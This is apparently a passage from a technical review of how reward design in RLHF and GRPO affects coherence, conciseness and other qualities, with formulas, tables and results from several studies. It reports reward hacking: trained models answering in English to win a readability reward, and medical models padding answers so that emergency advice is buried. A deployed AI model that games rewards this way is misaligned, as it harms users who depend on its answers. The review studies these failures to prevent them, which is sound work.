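The derivation starts from the ideal solution described earlier, which multiplies each answer's probability by e^{tr}, where t = 1/β. For small t, the change in the mean human rating and the KL divergence are approximately

$$\Delta J \approx \mathrm{Cov}(J,r)\,t+\tfrac12\kappa_{Jrr}\,t^2,\qquad d\approx\tfrac12\sigma_r^2t^2+\tfrac13\kappa_r t^3.$$

Here σ_r is the standard deviation of the reward among the reference model's answers, κ_r is the average of (r − r̄)³, and κ_Jrr is the average of (J − J̄)(r − r̄)². The gain grows in proportion to t but the KL divergence grows with t², so the gain grows with the square root of the divergence. Write c for Cov(J, r). Solving the second equation for t and substituting the result into the first gives

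$$A=\frac{c\sqrt2}{\sigma_r}$$

and

$$B=\frac{1}{\sigma_r^2}\left(\kappa_{Jrr}-\frac{2c\,\kappa_r}{3\sigma_r^2}\right).$$

A is √2 times the correlation between reward and rating, multiplied by the standard deviation of the rating. If A is negative, a small amount of optimisation lowers the rating on that dimension. B describes how the curve starts to bend. If A is positive and B is negative, the gain is beginning to level off.

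In the sourdough example, the formula predicts the change in helpfulness accurately when optimisation is weak but not when it is strong. Among the reference model's answers, helpfulness has a covariance of about −0.12 with the reward, which gives A = −0.70 and B = 0.01. At β = 1, the KL divergence is 0.031, and both the formula and the exact calculation give a fall of 0.12 in helpfulness, from 3.50 to 3.38. At β = 0.05, the divergence is about 6.7 and the formula gives a fall of 1.7, but helpfulness rises to 3.98. The formula fails here because the rare answer C has almost no effect on the covariance but dominates when optimisation is strong.

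### Three reward models and four dimensions

Choi, Nam and Lee estimated A and B for three reward models on SummEval, a dataset in which three experts and five crowd workers rated each of 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5. The last two columns below show the formula's result at d = 0.10 and the average gain when the researchers gave more weight to high-reward summaries in held-out parts of the dataset. They trained no model for this comparison.

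| Human-rated dimension | Reward model | A | B | Gain from formula | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Skywork | 0.2602 | 0.0086 | 0.083 | 0.080 |
| Coherence | ArmoRM | 0.2615 | −0.0505 | 0.078 | 0.077 |
| Coherence | DeBERTa | 0.2232 | −0.0908 | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Consistency | Skywork | 0.2722 | −0.1991 | 0.066 | 0.067 |
| Consistency | ArmoRM | 0.2226 | −0.1322 | 0.057 | 0.058 |
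| Consistency | DeBERTa | 0.1906 | −0.1558 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Fluency | Skywork | 0.1694 | −0.1229 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Fluency | ArmoRM | 0.1877 | −0.1142 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Fluency | DeBERTa | 0.1410 | −0.1145 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Relevance | Skywork | 0.2750 | −0.0644 | 0.081 | 0.080 |
| Relevance | ArmoRM | 0.2675 | −0.0749 | 0.077 | 0.078 |
| Relevance | DeBERTa | 0.2115 | −0.0745 | 0.059 | 0.059 |

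For Skywork, the calculations for coherence and consistency are:

$$0.2602\sqrt{0.10}+0.0086(0.10)=0.083$$

$$0.2722\sqrt{0.10}-0.1991(0.10)=0.066$$

Consistency has a slightly larger A than coherence, so a forecast from correlation alone would rank it higher, at 0.086 against 0.082. Its negative B reverses that order. The 95% interval for B runs from −0.256 to −0.138 for consistency and from −0.040 to 0.062 for coherence, so the data support levelling off for consistency but don't show which way the curve bends for coherence.

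The coefficients come from the full set of summaries, so the close match in the table does not test prediction. In a stricter test, Choi, Nam and Lee estimated the coefficients from 480 summaries and predicted the gains on the other 1,120. For Skywork, the average error at d = 0.10 was 0.0113 with both A and B and 0.0155 with A alone. Including B cut the error for consistency from 0.0225 to 0.0134 but made almost no difference for coherence.

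All twelve gains are positive, so gentle optimisation against any of these general-purpose rewards should raise all four dimensions, though by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The calculation pools the summaries, so some of the gain may come from favouring articles that are easier to summarise, which a trained policy cannot do because it does not choose its prompts.

### Limits of the local formula

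The approximation holds only near the reference model. Choi, Nam and Lee checked it mainly up to d = 0.10, and even picking the better of two samples typically produces a divergence of about 0.19. If extended, Skywork's consistency curve would peak at 0.093 when d = 0.47, but that is only the turning point of this parabola, and the researchers warn against treating such a peak as the highest attainable gain.

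When they used GPT-4o as the judge, giving more weight to summaries it scored highly raised all four human-rated dimensions at d = 0.10. But people rated the summaries with GPT-4o's highest scores below average on two of those dimensions. Very strong optimisation would concentrate on these summaries, so early gains on every dimension can be followed by later losses on some.

The formula also relates gain to KL divergence rather than to training time. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that policy-gradient training is slow when the reward varies little among the answers the policy usually writes, even if the reward ranks those answers perfectly. The minimum time for a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the reward's variance. So when a coherence reward is near its ceiling, a lack of change in coherence after a few hundred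 steps is weak evidence about what longer training would do. The variance also depends on the policy, so a reward that works well for one language model may train another slowly.

### A check with trained models

Choi, Nam and Lee also compared their forecasts with actual DPO training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 968 pairs, each made up of the answers Skywork scored highest and lowest out of eight. In place of human raters, they used a DeBERTa reward model that played no part in training. To measure the gain, they took 32 answers by the reference model to each of 200 new prompts and weighted each answer by how much more or less likely the trained model was to write it than the reference model was.

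At an average divergence of 0.040, the forecast gain was about 0.038. The ideal solution would have gained 0.042 on the same answers, but DPO gained only 0.021. The forecast's average error was 0.017, not much better than the 0.021 from predicting no gain. Using A alone gave a worse forecast of DPO's gain but a better one of the ideal gain. Including B therefore helped partly by coincidence, because it lowered the forecast and DPO happened to fall short of the ideal gain.

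The experiment supports the direction of the forecast more than its size. It used no human ratings or newly generated answers, and the DeBERTa model gave only one overall score, so the experiment doesn't test whether the formula can predict separate changes in coherence and helpfulness during training.

### What happens under strong optimisation

The best-known curve for strong optimisation comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A 6-billion-parameter reward model took the place of human raters and supplied the reference score. Its preferences served as training data for smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then trained policies against the proxies with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. As training continued, the reference score rose and then fell. With s for the square root of the KL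 divergence, the curve was approximately

$$R(s)=s(\alpha-\gamma\log s),$$

where α and γ are fitted constants. The curve peaks at s = e^{α/γ−1} and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Larger proxies had a smaller γ, so the peak came later. A KL penalty didn't improve the reference score at a given divergence. It worked much like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on the training settings.

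The curve cannot be joined to the local formula because its slope is infinite at zero, where Gao and colleagues note that it probably fails. For best-of-N sampling they fitted s(α − γs), which has the same algebraic form as A√d + Bd with a negative B. However, they fitted α and γ to results from strong optimisation, whereas A and B come from the reference model's answers. Their reference score is also a single number, so we cannot tell from its fall which quality declined, or whether one improved at another's expense.

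*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a similar pattern in DPO and related methods. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the reference score, and the same type of curve fitted them well. Correcting the training objective for length changed the win rate at a given divergence but didn't remove over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. Long answers are therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the decline in win rate.

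How far optimisation can usefully go also depends on how much preference data the reward model has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied a simplified model in which the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they proved that

$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

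where σ is the standard deviation of true quality and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is the smaller term, the limit is σ√(2K). The first term of the local formula, A√d, equals this limit multiplied by the correlation between reward and human rating. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation cannot raise the limit, and doubling a large dataset extends the useful divergence by only about 0.7. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reference model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters fitted this pattern closely. They used best-of-N sampling and direct reweighting of answers, so they don't show how close policy-gradient training comes to the limit.

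Comparing a real run with any of these curves requires care with units. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a GRPO run on a legal-reasoning model in which accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 0.500 at step 15 to 0.333 at step 45, while the reported KL divergence rose from 0.0009 to 0.007. If those KL figures were for whole answers, a standard bound (Pinsker's inequality) would limit the difference in accuracy between the two checkpoints to about 8 percentage points for sampled answers, but the observed drop was about 17 points. The figures may instead be averages per token, which can add up to a large divergence over a long answer. The small test set or the way the model generated its answers could also have contributed to the drop. A small KL divergence in a training log is therefore not enough to show that optimisation changed the model only slightly.

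Collecting new preferences as the policy changes can reduce over-optimisation. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of gathering preferences on the latest policy's answers, retraining the reward model and optimising a policy again. A larger reward model supplied the preferences in place of people. In the first round, the larger model's score fell below zero once KL divergence exceeded about 200, but by the fourth round it stayed positive. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

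The best results came from training each reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far and restarting the policy from the original model each time. Policies that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover. New rounds also make conflict harder to predict, because A and B depend on both the reward and the answers that the starting policy writes. If either changes, Choi, Nam and Lee's coefficients need to be re-estimated, and a dimension that gained in the first round may not gain in the next.

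## Combining several dimensions into one reward

Forecasts of which dimensions will gain depend on the reward, and the reward depends on how its designers combine the dimensions. Most use a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\,s_k(x,y)$$

Here s_k is the answer's score on dimension k and w_k is that dimension's weight. In a sum, a gain on one dimension can offset a loss on another at a fixed rate, so an answer that loses one point on dimension j keeps the same reward if it gains w_j/w_k points on dimension k. For example, NVIDIA's reward model gave complexity slightly more weight than coherence, so one more point of complexity, which may only mean harder vocabulary, fully offsets the loss of a point of coherence.

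The rate is the same no matter how poor the answer already is. A drop in coherence from 4 to 3 lowers the reward as much as a drop from 1 to 0, although most readers would mind the second far more. The rate also doesn't account for how hard each dimension is to improve. If the policy often samples answers with an extra point of complexity but rarely samples answers with an extra point of coherence, training mostly reinforces complexity.

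People often want strength on one dimension to compensate for weakness on another. For example, a reader may prefer a much more complete answer even if its prose is slightly rougher. Compensation becomes a problem when one failure makes the rest of the answer nearly worthless, as when medical advice omits the instruction to call an ambulance.

A weighted sum can also rank a balanced answer below a lopsided one, whatever the weights. Suppose one answer scores 4 on helpfulness and 1 on coherence, a second scores 1 and 4, and a third scores 2.4 on both. If the weights add up to 1, the third answer's reward is always 2.4, while at least one of the other two gets 2.5 or more.

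### Why the dimension with the larger spread dominates

Equal weights don't give dimensions equal influence. In GRPO, only differences within a group of answers affect the advantage, so a dimension on which the answers score almost alike has little effect. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived how closely the advantage follows each dimension. For an unweighted sum and a large group, the correlation is

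$$\mathrm{Corr}(s_i,A)=\frac{\sigma_i^2+\sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{Cov}(s_i,s_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma},$$

where σ_i is the standard deviation of dimension i and σ is that of the sum. If the dimensions are uncorrelated, this reduces to σ_i/σ, so a dimension with twice the spread has twice the correlation with the advantage.

The effect is easy to see in a group of four invented answers:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Coherence | Sum | Advantage |
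|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 1.70 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.84 | 1.54 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.88 | 1.18 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 1.02 | −1.25 |

Helpfulness and coherence have equal weight in the reward, but helpfulness varies about seven times as much in this group, so ranking the answers by total reward gives the same order as ranking them by helpfulness. The most coherent answer has the lowest advantage. Across the group, the advantage has a correlation of almost 1 with helpfulness and −0.99 with coherence, so training on groups like this one would lower coherence.

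Coherence scores may often vary less than helpfulness scores. In HelpSteer2, the standard deviation of coherence was about half that of helpfulness, although that figure covers answers to many prompts rather than a single group.

Ichihara and colleagues saw a severe case when they trained small language models to translate English into Japanese with one reward for accuracy and another for readability, which favours easy Japanese vocabulary. In the training run they plotted, the readability reward consistently had the larger spread. GRPO raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. Some of the model's outputs were in English, which could score well on readability because it contains no difficult Japanese words.

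When the researchers normalised each reward separately before adding them, readability rose only to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini, these translations beat the untrained model's 68.8% of the time, while the GRPO model's translations did so 35.6% of the time.

A further experiment suggests that the readability score contributed as much to the problem as the normalisation did. When translating into Chinese, the GRPO model answered in another language 68.7% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the untrained model. Adding a large penalty for other languages cut the GRPO model's rate to 1.2% and raised its win rate from 33.2% to 71.5%. Separate normalisation with the same penalty reached 74.0%, so most of the improvement came from fixing the loophole in the readability score.

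### Normalising each dimension separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, developed the version of separate normalisation on which several later methods build. They normalise each reward within its group, add the results and then normalise again over the whole batch of prompts. Some methods carry out the last step within each group instead. For the four answers, normalising each dimension, averaging and normalising again within the group gives:

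| Answer | Helpfulness, normalised | Coherence, normalised | Average | Final advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | −1.34 | −0.04 | −0.54 |
| 2 | 0.63 | −0.45 | 0.09 | 1.31 |
| 3 | −0.63 | 0.45 | −0.09 | −1.31 |
| 4 | −1.26 | 1.34 | 0.04 | 0.54 |

Answer 2 now comes first, because it is clearly above average in helpfulness and only a little below average in coherence. Helpfulness and coherence are equally correlated with the advantage, at only about 0.07. The more helpful answers in this group are always less coherent, so a balanced reward pushes the policy only weakly towards either quality.

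The last step magnifies small differences between the answers. The averages lie between −0.09 and 0.09, and this step divides them by their standard deviation of 0.07, which makes them about 14 times as large. If the judge had given answer 1 a coherence score of 0.82 instead of 0.80, answer 2's advantage would have dropped from 1.31 to −0.12, and answer 4 would have come first.

Normalising over the batch reduces this problem. If the two dimensions were uncorrelated in the other groups, the four advantages would lie between about −0.13 and 0.13, so this near-tie would have little effect on the update. But the first step still gives a gap of 0.12 in coherence about the same influence as a gap of 0.8 in helpfulness. This helps if the small gap reflects a real difference in coherence, but it amplifies noise if the judge can't reliably distinguish 0.80 from 0.92.

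Group statistics may not be essential. Ichihara and colleagues also tried a fixed mean and standard deviation for each reward, estimated from earlier data, and accuracy did not collapse. They caution that these values differ between kinds of text, but the result suggests that most of the benefit comes from putting the rewards on a comparable scale.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on mathematics problems, using one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

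| Training | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO on the summed reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only for correct answers | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only for correct answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The apparent trade-off between brevity and accuracy under the plain length reward may arise because writing a short answer is much easier than solving a hard problem. In a smaller model, both methods earned almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Changing the weights did little to correct this. When Liu and colleagues cut the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong answers on AIME changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. It rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25.

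Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, the model became more accurate and much briefer than before training. The 2.3-point gain on AIME is weak evidence alone because AIME has few problems, but accuracy also rose on the other four mathematics benchmarks. The loss of accuracy relative to the starting model was therefore avoidable. Almost eliminating long answers may still reduce accuracy somewhat, since the most accurate model exceeded the length limit more often than the one trained with the plain length reward.

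### Falling conciseness inside a rising total

Many recent rewards use a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for one prompt. A judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. The total weight of a dimension then depends on how many criteria concern it. If eight of ten equally weighted criteria are about completeness and one is about style, completeness has eight times the weight of style, even if nobody intended this.

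Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, examined the parts of such a total. They trained Qwen3-4B on chat prompts and had GPT-5.4 sort the criteria into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning helpfulness, communication style and safety. The total reward kept rising, but the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose and then fell, and its communication style score levelled off.

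A level score can conceal a decline if the dimensions overlap. For example, an answer that follows instructions more closely may also meet some style criteria. To remove the overlap, Xia and colleagues put the dimensions in order and used linear regression to predict each one from those before it. They then kept the part that the regression could not explain:

$$u_p=\frac{v_p-\beta_p^{\top}v_{<p}}{\tau_p}$$

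Here v_p is the score on dimension p, v_{<p} contains the scores on the earlier dimensions, β_p holds the regression coefficients and τ_p is the standard deviation of the residual. The residuals for communication style and factual reliability both fell clearly. For style, this means that the score was getting worse relative to what the earlier scores predict, which could happen even if the style score itself stayed level. The residual also depends on the order of the dimensions.

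Training samples associated with the decline contained lists of irrelevant or redundant material, which met more criteria but made the answers harder to read. For a more direct measure, Xia and colleagues separated out the conciseness criteria, which made up a third of the weight of communication style, and found that the score on them fell steadily. The residual and the conciseness score are not independent, because both come from the same judge's verdicts. But answers to Arena-Hard prompts also grew longer, from an average of 3,744 at step 400 to 5,180 at step 600.

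As in the second table for the four answers above, their remedy normalises each dimension within the group, averages the dimensions with equal weights and normalises the result within the group again. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, the model trained this way scored 72.46 on Arena-Hard, compared with 67.41 for the raw rubric reward, a gain of 5.05 points. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics, the gain was 1.92 points, from 53.76 to 55.68. This gain may be smaller because the medical training rubrics already spread their weight more evenly across dimensions.

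Equal weights without normalisation scored 2.65 points below the raw rubric reward on Arena-Hard. Xia and colleagues attribute this to dimensions with a wide spread dominating the average, as Ichihara and colleagues' formula would predict.

The remedy slowed the loss of conciseness but didn't stop it. Answers averaged 4,496 in length at step 600, shorter than with the raw reward but well above the 3,279 at step 400. Balancing also cannot add a quality that the rubric leaves out. A reward model trained on overall preferences, used by itself, scored 77.08 on Arena-Hard, more than the balanced rubric. That reward had an advantage because Arena-Hard is also based on preferences, but the result suggests that gaps in the rubrics mattered as well as their weights.

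### Coverage that replaces the important advice

Separate normalisation changes how much each dimension contributes, but the contributions are still added together. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines the effect of that addition by training Qwen3-4B on medical questions with GRPO and an additive rubric reward, using three random seeds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then scored the answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was the HealthBench score on question-specific criteria, the same kind that training rewarded. Appropriateness used criteria that physicians had agreed on and that training had not used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

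Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. In one emergency, the model told the user to call 911 only after more than 2,000 characters of other material.

The reward had this weakness before training began. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without analysing it added 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test changed the reward by only +0.3, and deleting the most important advice changed it by −0.9. Both effects were no larger than noise, since a harmless paraphrase changed the reward by +1.1. An answer could therefore lose its most important advice and still score higher if it also named one more relevant item.

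The study then varied one part of the training at a time:

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Additive reward | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Additive, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Additive, critical criteria weighted three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Additive, KL penalty with β = 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 |
| Additive, KL penalty with β = 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 |
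| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric, the proposed remedy | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Length cannot fully explain the drop in appropriateness, because ProRubric's answers were longer, at 9,800 characters against 6,800, and scored almost ten points higher. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but recovered only 1.1 points of appropriateness. Length may still have done some harm, since the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

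The judge GPT-5.6-luna also found that appropriateness fell sharply, from 33.7 to 14.4. A judge from the same family as the training judge found a smaller fall, from 78.0 to 69.8. Judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with individual physicians' verdicts nearly as well as physicians agreed with each other (balanced F1 scores of 0.62 and 0.65), but it did less well on complex answers.

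The weaker KL penalty in the table removed most of the coverage gain but left appropriateness near its low point. The stronger one restored most of the lost appropriateness, but only 1.8 of the 5.5 points of extra coverage remained. With the additive reward, the penalty mainly limited how much the model changed.

The researchers also trained the model to imitate example answers released with the training rubrics. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, so exposure to this kind of material did not cause the collapse. Its coverage was about as high as ProRubric's. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes ProRubric's remaining shortfall as a Pareto trade-off, but the imitation-trained model improved on the untrained model in both appropriateness and coverage. A model of this size can therefore have both, at least when it has good answers to imitate. However, the imitation-trained model's scores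 on multiple-choice questions in medicine and science fell by five to six points.

ProRubric changes how the criteria combine. A language model sorts them into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation and rewrites each group as one description. A group earns its weight only if all its criteria hold. Each description also ends with a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. If the criteria in group g hold independently with probabilities p_i, a small increase in one of them changes the expected reward at the rate

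$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{W_g}{\sum_h W_h}\prod_{j\in g,\,j\neq i}p_j,$$

where W_g is the group's total weight. Suppose the policy meets two easy criteria 90% of the time and a critical one 20% of the time. In a sum with equal weights, improving any of them by the same amount earns the same reward. In a group, improving the critical criterion earns 4.5 times as much as improving an easy one, because 0.9 × 0.9 is 4.5 times 0.9 × 0.2.

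The edits to the untrained answers show how the incentives changed. Under ProRubric, naming an item raised the score by only 2.2 points, and adding a needless test lowered it by 5.8. Deleting the key advice still lowered it by just 2.2, so ProRubric only slightly corrected the weak penalty for leaving that advice out.

The model trained with ProRubric scored 36.8 for appropriateness, recovering 10.8 of the 28.1 lost points but remaining far below its starting score of 54.1. The groups still add together, so extra material can still raise the reward. Larger groups would leave less room for this, but they make rewards sparser. When the researchers merged everything into one group, all the answers in about two thirds of the sampled sets received the same reward, so the policy had nothing to learn from those sets. This version scored 36.9 for appropriateness and slightly lower than ProRubric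 for coverage.

Two alternatives to strict grouping also produced this improvement. Giving partial credit within groups reached 36.3, and a single overall score for the unchanged list reached 36.7. None of these rewards scores every criterion separately and adds up the results.

The additive reward did not cause a collapse everywhere. The researchers compared four domains with a separate set of general criteria, such as whether the answer addresses the main request first and avoids unnecessary material. Training changed the score as follows:

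| Domain | Additive reward | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In writing, the score rose substantially, and both judges overwhelmingly preferred the trained model in direct comparisons. In dialogue, the score fell modestly, mostly because of unnecessary material, but both judges still preferred the trained model overall, one only narrowly. In science, the judges disagreed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's more complete answers, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's.

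Part of the difference may come from how easily an answer can meet the criteria. In medicine, naming an item raised the reward 32% as much as adding real substance did. The figure was 13% in dialogue, and naming an item had no detectable effect in writing or science. However, the tasks and the rubrics differ between domains, so the study can't separate their effects. It also doesn't explain why writing improved, since adding unrequested substance raised the reward there too.

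### What other methods can and cannot repair

Randomly ignoring some criteria during training can make each one a less reliable target. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) dropped 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, using the same selection for every answer in a group. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns nothing when that criterion is dropped. In an 8-billion-parameter model, dropping about half the criteria raised the average late-training score from 28.2 to 30.1 on a hard medical benchmark and from 50.4 to 57.4 on research questions. These scores came from a stronger judge than the one used in training.

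The improvement came mainly from a slower decline. With dropout, the score on research questions still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without it. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave a lower medical score than dropping none. Yang and colleagues also show that, before normalisation, dropout multiplies the average advantage by a constant. Over many steps, a gain on one criterion can therefore still offset a loss on another at the same rate, and qualities missing from the rubric still go unrewarded. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, dropout raised the Arena-Hard score by at most 2.13 points, less than half the gain from balancing the dimensions.

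Training on one dimension at a time prevents a high score on one dimension from making up for a low score on another within each stage. Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, using five dimensions of HealthBench, including accuracy, completeness and communication quality. Across four model sizes, the overall score was 0.011 to 0.026 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than with training on the summed reward. They point out that the summed reward varies less among sampled answers than any one dimension does, with a variance of 0.10 against 0.16 to 0.20. However, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a smaller variance doesn't by itself make the advantages smaller. The alternating reward doesn't protect accuracy while the model trains on communication quality, and the order of the dimensions affected the results.

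A constraint sets a minimum score on one dimension, and gains on other dimensions can't make up for falling below it. For instance, a designer could require a coherence score of at least 3 and maximise helpfulness among the answers that meet it. In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) used judges to check for known failures, such as a wrong answer to a mathematics problem or a refusal of a harmless request. Training then favoured answers that passed every check and had a high reward. To write such checks, designers need to know the reward model's weaknesses in advance. A constraint also gives no incentive to improve the constrained dimension beyond the minimum.

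Gradient balancing acts on the parameter update instead of the reward. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, calculated a separate gradient for each objective, rescaled the gradients and found the weights α that make their combination as short as possible:

$$\min_{\alpha}\left\|\sum_i \alpha_i\,\tilde\nabla J_i\right\|^2,\qquad \alpha_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\alpha_i=1$$

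Here ∇̃J_i is the rescaled gradient of objective i. A small enough step along the shortest combination improves every objective, unless that combination is zero, in which case no small step can improve them all.

They applied this to Mistral-7B, which initially scored 2.33 for helpfulness and 1.78 for harmlessness. Training for helpfulness alone gave 9.52 and −11.77, and training for harmlessness alone gave −7.21 and 13.05. Gradient balancing reached 7.48 and 7.92, improving both. The method can avoid sacrificing one objective as long as some change to the model would improve them all. But it relies on the same scores as a weighted sum, so it can raise a faulty coherence score without making the text clearer. It also doesn't protect a quality that has no objective of its own. To save memory, Li and colleagues calculated the gradients only for the model's last layer, so the guarantee doesn't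 strictly cover the full update.

Comparing answers by Pareto dominance avoids exchange rates, because no gain can offset a loss on another dimension. *GPDPO* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs in which one answer dominates the other to improve an earlier method, which discards any answer that scores above its group's average on one reward and below it on another. In the paper's tool-use task, 23% to 27% of the discarded answers had exactly the correct sequence of tool calls, and 87% to 88% either dominated another answer in the group or were dominated by one. Pareto comparisons recover some of the information in those answers. But they cannot help with the four answers in the worked example, because the earlier method would discard all four and none dominates another.

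Finally, researchers can train a family of models with different weights, as Tsoi and Dönmez did, and plot their scores. The plot shows which combinations of scores a reward design can reach and lets users choose among them. But different weights don't always produce different behaviour, as Liu and colleagues found with the length reward. A family trained on weighted sums may also miss balanced answers, and every model in it inherits the flaws of the scores in the sum. For example, if all the models learn to list unnecessary medical terms, the plot shows only the best results among models with that fault.

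## What happens to coherence and readability under reinforcement learning

Coherence combines several qualities that training can change separately. An answer may have perfect grammar but be confusingly organised, or it may be easy to follow until it contradicts itself near the end. A multilingual model can switch languages partway through a well-organised argument. On HelpSteer, coherence and helpfulness rose together, but that experiment used a form of DPO and measured coherence with a single score. Studies of policy-gradient training usually measure only one or two of these qualities, and their results differ.

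### Summaries that people rated

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. They fitted a reward model to people's choices between pairs of summaries, then optimised policies with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters against it, using PPO with a KL penalty. People rated the resulting summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage of the post, accuracy, coherence (how easy the summary was to read on its own) and overall quality.

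The models trained with reinforcement learning beat the supervised baselines on all four dimensions, with the largest gain in coverage. Summaries from the larger model received full marks for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for summaries by the people who wrote the posts. Every model scored high on coherence, including the supervised ones, so reinforcement learning had little room to improve it.

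The trained models wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of a post, and length explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over its supervised counterpart. However, the task limited summaries to fewer than 48 tokens. This left little room for rambling, which may be one reason coherence held up.

The reward partly favoured coherent text. In tests by Stiennon and colleagues, the larger reward model scored a text's first three sentences higher in their original order than in a shuffled order 75.5% of the time. It was much worse at penalising repetition, scoring a post's title higher than the same title written twice only 58.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the smaller reward model.

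In an experiment with an earlier reward model, optimising more strongly by weakening the KL penalty first improved the summaries and then made them worse, until higher predicted scores corresponded to lower human preference. The raters gave only an overall preference, so the experiment doesn't show whether coherence, accuracy or coverage was responsible.

### Reasoning that becomes hard to read

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reward often depends only on the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an extreme case, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO from a base model that had never learned to follow instructions. The model earned reward for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right tags, but not for making that reasoning readable. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes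 mixed English with Chinese.

The KL penalty did little to prevent this. Its coefficient was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The policy could therefore move far from the original model over 10,400 steps without a large penalty at any point.

For the next model, R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It also added a reward for language consistency:

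$$r_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}$$

DeepSeek tested this reward separately on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from R1's outputs. Language consistency gradually declined during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. The reward left mathematics performance about the same and slightly lowered coding performance. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding performance because people prefer the more readable reasoning.

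The language reward still allows some mixing because it is only one term in the total reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and reasoning with 80% of its words in the target language loses 0.2 points. Mixing then increases the expected total reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points. The language reward also doesn't measure organisation, so rambling in the target language receives the full score.

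A reward can target other aspects of readability too. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) examines whether the written reasoning affects the model's answer and whether it is explicit enough for an outside checker to reach the same answer. Rewarding only correct answers ensured neither property. A joint reward improved both without lowering accuracy, so the unclear reasoning was at least partly avoidable.

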